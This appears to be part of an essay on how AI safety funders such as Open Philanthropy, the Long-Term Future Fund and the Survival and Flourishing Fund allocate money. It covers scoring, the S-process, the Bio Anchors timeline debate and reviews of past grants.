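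Karnofsky's case for funding AI safety was closer to sequence thinking. In 2016 he argued that there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and Open Philanthropy says it began funding this work partly because AI could be transformative. Later, in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said the team was making very large decisions on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century. He added that one could argue for much of this even if the chance were only 0.1%. He had warned GiveWell's readers about arguments that rely on such small probabilities, but he didn't need one because his own estimate was over 10%.

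Waiting for better numbers can also do harm. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she regretted how slowly the organization had acted on lead poisoning, which irreversibly harms children's brains. It first considered the problem in 2019 but delayed, partly to wait for more data. Lead is a much easier case than AI because researchers can measure it in blood. A funder who waited for comparable data on AI catastrophe would probably never make a grant.

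### Scores, votes and the S-process

Smaller funders have to combine the opinions of several evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many modest grants to individuals, has done this by voting. Its managers have described scoring applications from −5 to +5 and funding those whose average score passes a threshold, which was about 2.5 for a long time. The threshold can rise when money is short.

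The scale limits how much one opinion can count. A manager who thinks an application is a thousand times better than a typical one can still give it only 5. If a colleague gives it −1, the average is 2 and the application fails, while an application that gets 3 from both managers succeeds. This protects the fund against one person's bad calculation but also makes unusual projects harder to fund.

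The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a method called the *S-process* (short for "simulation process") that favours strong individual opinions. Each evaluator, called a recommender, states how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The donors also state how much they want to defer to each recommender. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, recommenders revise their numbers after talking to one another, and the donors in the round it describes could adjust the final amounts.

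Here is a simplified round with invented numbers. Clara and David each have $500,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each of them values every additional $100,000 an organization receives, whether it comes from Clara or David.

| Organization | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0 |
| Policy group | 0 | 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 |
| Training course | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 2 |

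Clara goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab, which she values at 10. David gives $100,000 to the policy group, which he values at 9. They make the same choices on their next turns. On her third turn, Clara values more money for the lab at only 6, so she funds the training course, which she values at 7. David would have funded the course next, but now that Clara has, he values another $100,000 for it at 4, so he gives to the policy group again. After ten turns, the lab and the policy group have $400,000 each and the course has $200,000.

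David thinks the lab is worthless, but it gets as much as any other organization. If the scores had been averaged, it might have received nothing. A project therefore needs only one enthusiast, which suits a field where experts disagree about what would help. But in this simplified version, David can't stop a grant he thinks is harmful.

The method also makes exaggeration less useful. If Clara tripled all her numbers, the result would stay the same, because the algorithm only compares her values with one another. If a funder instead averaged the two sets of numbers and gave each $100,000 to the organization with the highest average, the lab would get $400,000 and the others $300,000 each. If Clara then tripled her numbers, the lab would get $500,000 and the policy group $200,000.

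But Clara can still get a result she prefers by hiding what she thinks. If she claims that the training course is worth nothing, she spends her whole $500,000 on the lab, and David pays for the course. The course still gets $200,000, the lab gets $100,000 more, and the policy group gets $100,000 less. When recommenders discuss their numbers, they might notice this, or they might learn who is likely to pay for what.

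The algorithm's precision is not evidence that 10 was the right value for the lab. Like a formula that imitates an expert, the process records the recommenders' judgments and combines them consistently, so the choice of recommenders matters a great deal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists nine of the twelve participants, among them Nate Soares, who leads an institute that expects AI to be extremely dangerous, and Irene Solaiman, who works on the social effects of AI. The twelve worked in three separate tracks, two of them devoted to fairness and freedom. The fund's main track for 2026 has six recommenders and $10–20 million.

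### Did Bio Anchors steer Open Philanthropy's money?

The sharpest dispute about a funder's use of a model concerns Cotra's 2020 report, Bio Anchors. Yudkowsky (2025) wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that bad beliefs about AI had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. His examples were Cotra's median date of 2050 for transformative AI and Carlsmith's 5% risk of catastrophe. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that such views would determine whether his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got money.

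Yudkowsky asked for evidence that funders had allocated substantial money based on shorter timelines or higher risk estimates before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He said internal debate would not count, because an organization can tolerate dissenters and still ignore them.

The timing suggests that Open Philanthropy's expectations came before the model. It had been funding AI safety for several years when, as *Biological Anchors* describes, it asked Cotra for the report. Karnofsky gave his 10% figure in 2016 and much the same figure after reading the report. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the report forecast. Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which eight people, most of them well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew their forecasts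 privately. Their median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of these was 2034. The exercise is better evidence against Yudkowsky's complaint about Oxford than against his complaint about Open Philanthropy.

In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy defended the organization. He agreed that its view around 2020 amounted to a median of about 30 years until advanced AI and a 10% risk of ruin, but he thought this had made little difference to its grants for technical research. He reasoned that if AI arrives late, other people will have time to work on safety, so a funder gets more for her money by preparing for an early arrival, even if she considers it unlikely.

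Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose a quick research project is worth 8 if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and 1 if it arrives later, while a slow programme to train new researchers is worth 2 either way. If p is the chance of an early arrival,

value of the quick project = 8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7p.

The quick project is better whenever p is above about 14%. Cotra's model gave about 17%, which makes the project worth 2.2, while a forecaster who said 50% would value it at 4.5. Either estimate leads to the same choice, but the forecaster should be willing to fund many more projects like it and spend her reserves sooner. Open Philanthropy could therefore have picked sensible projects and still spent too little on them.

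Another commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. He quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that without the 10% figure, AI would probably still have been a focus, but a lower priority. This is good evidence that a probability influenced the budget, though the probability was Karnofsky's own, not a model's output.

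Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, also replied. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, so he accepts that his old timelines may look bad. He distinguished good predictions from good decisions, and compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, not the full range of its possible future prices. He said he had repeatedly asked what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He also thought that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted it to spend more overall, with more on alignment research and less on policy. In his view, following their advice would often have made its decisions worse.

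Karnofsky's argument is reasonable, but nobody can check the last part, because Open Philanthropy did not take the other path. He was also defending his own decisions, and by then he had joined the AI company Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

Yudkowsky was unconvinced. He imagined a sinking ship on which one passenger shouts for everyone to get to the lifeboats, while a man in an expensive suit says there is a 10% chance it will sink within a week. The man admits there is a risk, but he makes people less likely to move. Yudkowsky also thought that researchers know what their funder wants to hear. The researcher from the funded centre remembered the opposite problem, when someone from Open Philanthropy refused to tell him its view on a question so that grantees would not simply adopt it.

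The models and reports a funder publishes may differ from what its advisers and the people who allocate its money believe. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short AI timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. If such secrecy was common, outsiders who read only the reports would have thought the organization's advisers expected AI later than they did.

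The researcher who defended Open Philanthropy called Bio Anchors the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others, and accepted that its argument was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense". Somebody objected that a funder shouldn't change her mind much because of a crazy argument, even if it is the best one available. People can produce crazy arguments for any date, so finding one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050. The researcher answered that someone who starts with only vague opinions can learn a lot from an argument with some connection to reality, and that a funder who waits for a better one is also making a decision. I think both points hold, and that a weak model can be a good reason to investigate or make a first grant but a bad reason to refuse one.

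Quantitative models may also change their users' intuitions, as Kokotajlo says Cotra's spreadsheet did for him. When he changed its parameters to ones he believed, he got a median arrival date for AI of about 2030, much sooner than Cotra expected. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that intuition comes first. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but did not think he had done so in this case.

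Nobody in these exchanges named a grant that Open Philanthropy made or refused because of Bio Anchors. The closest case is its grant to MIRI, but a commenter gave a different reason for the amount. Open Philanthropy had considered a range from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and the commenter said it chose the lowest amount for the signal it would send. The evidence fits the view that Bio Anchors mostly followed the institution's expectations and perhaps gave them more authority outside it. But nearly all of this evidence is people's memories of what they and their colleagues thought several years earlier.

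In 2023, Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views by running a contest for essays on AI timelines and risk. Yudkowsky complained that the prizes went to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. A reader of *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* also worried that the organization seemed to be treating the problem as less urgent at a critical time. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind, and how. The answer matters more than which side the winners took, because judges can reward a well-argued essay without believing it.

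### Reviews of past grants

Funders could settle some of these arguments by checking how their grants turned out. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019. About half had gone as well as he would have expected or better, about a quarter had gone worse, and he was very uncertain about the rest. This is a respectable record for speculative grants to individuals, but it is one person's assessment. The review also leaves out rejected applications, so it can't show whether the managers' scores identified the better applications.

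Open Philanthropy's staff often attach probabilities to predictions about a grant, such as whether the grantee will meet a particular goal. In a 2022 post, "How Accurate Are Our Predictions?", Javier Prieto reported on about 740 of these predictions that had resolved. They were fairly well calibrated, but their average Brier score was about 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 that staff would have scored by saying 50% every time. Grantmakers who can barely predict whether a project will meet its goals have good reason to be modest about estimates of how much it will reduce the risk of extinction. Some of the goals may have been hard for anyone to predict, though, and a grant can meet all its goals without doing any good.

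In a study of science funding, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement between reviewers of the same application. The agency had eventually funded all 25, however, so the reviewers were comparing good applications. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the agency had funded and found that those with better review scores led to more publications and citations. Review scores can therefore be informative on average even when individual reviewers disagree. AI safety funders would have trouble repeating Li and Agha's study, because they make far fewer grants and because citations are a poor measure of reduced risk.

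None of these reviews compares one way of choosing grants with another. The S-process makes such a comparison easier than most methods because it records how much each recommender valued every applicant. Five years after a round, independent reviewers who hadn't seen those numbers could rate what the applicants had achieved, including those that found money elsewhere. The fund could then check whether organizations with one enthusiastic supporter had done better than those everybody mildly liked. A voting fund could instead hold a lottery among applications just above and just below its threshold. Winners and losers would be similar on average, so the difference in their later results would show the effect of the money. Comparing winners with different scores would show whether the scores predicted results.
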